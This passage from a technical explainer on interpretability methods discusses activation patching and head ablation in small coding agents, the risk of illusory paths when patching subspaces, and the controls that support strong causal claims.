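Bellam (2026) encountered both problems in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* The study's agents use search tools to find the functions they need to change to resolve a software issue. Before an agent's first turn, Bellam inserted a ten-line search result that showed the correct location on at least one line. For the patching tests, a second version showed a wrong location of the same length instead. Bellam measured the difference between the two locations' logits at the first token where their names differ.

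Patching gave similar results in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 32 billion parameters. In the first three quarters of the layers, replacing the state at the line that shows the location restored a median of 85% to 98% of the difference. In the last quarter, replacing the states after the search result restored 90% to 92%. Bellam concludes that the shown location reaches the position where the model decides at every size.

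That conclusion is sound but limited. The two prompts differ only in the location shown, so if their outputs differ, the information must have reached the end. The models differed more in how often they favoured the correct location after seeing it. They preferred it to the wrong one in 72% of tasks at 1.7B, 93% at 4B and 99.6% at 32B.

Patching failed the study's reliability check in both Gemma 4 models tested. These models feed extra token information into each layer, so replacing the residual stream at the changed tokens leaves some of the differences in place. A patching method that works in one architecture may therefore be incomplete in another.

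Bellam then ablated the ten heads with the largest patching effects, leaving out the first quarter of the layers. As a control, Bellam ablated random heads from the same layers. The table gives results for 100 tasks per model. The third column shows how often the first action named the correct file or definition.

| Model | Valid tool calls, before and after ablating the top heads | Correct first actions: no ablation / top heads / random heads | Drop in the logit difference beyond random heads |
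|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 93% → 0% | Not comparable | 4.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | 97% → 94% | 49% / 53% / 49% | 2.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99% → 98% | 65% / 49% / 66% | 1.94 |

Only the 32B model shows a specific effect on the action. Removing its top heads lowered the rate of correct first actions by 17 percentage points more than removing random heads (95% confidence interval 9 to 24). The model still chose correctly in about half of the tasks without these heads, so they are not always necessary.

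In the 4B model, the same procedure reduced the logit difference but not the number of correct actions. Other heads may have been enough to preserve the action, or the correct location may have started with a large lead. The two measurements also concern different choices, since the logit difference compares two locations inside a final submission, whereas the first action can be a further search. The 1.7B model stopped producing valid tool calls, so the loss of the location cannot be separated from general damage.

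These were exploratory analyses of where to edit code, not of expected values. They still show why a list of influential heads cannot replace an ablation test, and why an ablation test should also check that the model can still do the rest of the task.

### When a patch creates its own path

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) describes a further risk of patching only some directions within a vector. The patch can move information from a direction that later layers ignore into one that they read, even though the unpatched model never connects the two.

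Two numbers are enough to show how. Suppose a site holds the vector (p, q). It is (1, 0) in the run with "even" in the comment and (−1, 0) in the run with "odd". Later layers ignore p. They would respond to q, but q is 0 in both runs. The comment actually influences the answer through another token, whose contribution is 1 in the "even" run and −1 in the "odd" run. The preference for `True` is

m = 2q + contribution of the other token

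Without a patch, m is therefore 1 in the "even" run and −1 in the "odd" run. An experimenter now patches from "even" into "odd", but only along the diagonal direction u = (1, 1)/√2. The vectors differ by (2, 0), so the calculation is

change = [(2, 0) · u] u = (1, 1)

new vector = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

m = 2 × 1 − 1 = 1

The recovery score is 1, although this site contributes nothing to the difference in normal runs. Patching along the diagonal adds half of the difference in p to q. Replacing the whole vector gives (1, 0), which leaves m at −1 and the score at 0. Replacing p or q alone also gives a score of 0.

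This suggests two checks. The first is to compare the result with a patch of the whole vector, but this is not always enough, because the site may also contain a genuine route that gives the whole patch a high score. The second is to remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore and repeat the patch. In the example, only q would remain, and the effect would disappear because q is 0 in both runs.

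The second check is easiest inside an MLP block, where the output matrix determines which combinations of neuron activations can affect the rest of the model. In the residual stream, many later components read the same vector in different ways, so there is no simple way to separate the parts they use from the parts they don't.

Methods that search for a direction by how well it changes the output, such as distributed alignment search, are especially prone to this problem because an artificial path also produces a good score. In 2024, Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that the critics' definition of an illusion is too broad and would also rule out some intuitively correct explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how the critics trained and evaluated the directions.

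The direction q may not be inactive in general. It does not vary between these two prompts, but it might vary in other programs and carry useful information there. Checking this would require a larger set of prompts. Even if the model does use q elsewhere, that would not explain its answers on the original pair.

Merin points out that artificial paths cast more doubt on positive results than on null results like those for the unwritten sum. Such paths can create an effect where none exists, but there is no obvious reason they would make a real one vanish. Merin also calculated the directions from average states for each digit instead of searching for directions that changed the answer.

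### Controls for a strong claim

Suppose a researcher claims that a few directions at the `0` in `compute` carry the meaning of the comment to the expected value. A high recovery score would need support from at least these controls:

| Control | How to apply it here | Alternative explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random donors | Copy the same directions from an unrelated function | Any foreign state has the same effect |
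| Matched random subspaces | Change equally many random directions by an equal amount | The size of the change matters, not its content |
| Held-out programs | Find the directions in some functions and test them in others | The directions fit only the original examples |
| Written answers | Count how often the model writes the predicted value | The logits move too little to change the answer |

A random donor should come from a similar position in a working program. Otherwise, the control mainly tests how much an unnatural state disrupts the model. The random donor's effect should also be subtracted from the matching donor's, not just reported, because in the loop transplant an unrelated run had about half the effect of the matching one.

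A random subspace can have as many directions as the tested one and still change the state much less when patched. Ouro's state has 2,048 dimensions, so nine random directions capture on average less than 0.5% of the squared difference between two states. Nine directions chosen for a quantity that varies between the prompts can capture much more. Patching the directions for Merin's sum produced the predicted digit in 1.7% of pairs, compared with 0.1% for random directions and 3.2% for the directions for a − b, which is not a step in those problems. The random comparison alone would have suggested a small effect for Merin's sum. It is therefore useful to also test directions for an irrelevant quantity and to scale the random change to the same length as the tested one.

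Held-out programs need to differ from the original ones in more than their numbers. Merin found the directions using half of the question templates and tested them on the other half. A comparable test for `compute` would use functions with different conditions and comments. A narrow test can miss a lot, as with the directions that switched "dog" and "cat" in every held-out case but almost never switched "fox" and "owl". Testing on held-out programs does not rule out an artificial path, since the same path may work in every program. Ruling one out requires the checks on the directions themselves.

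The written answer should change to the value the patch predicts, not just to something else. When Merin replaced Ouro's answer component with an average, about two thirds of the digits changed, but the partner's sum produced its predicted digit only about as often as chance. Counting every change would have made this look like a success. To support a claim about which value the model writes, an experiment has to show both the shift in the logits and the predicted answer.
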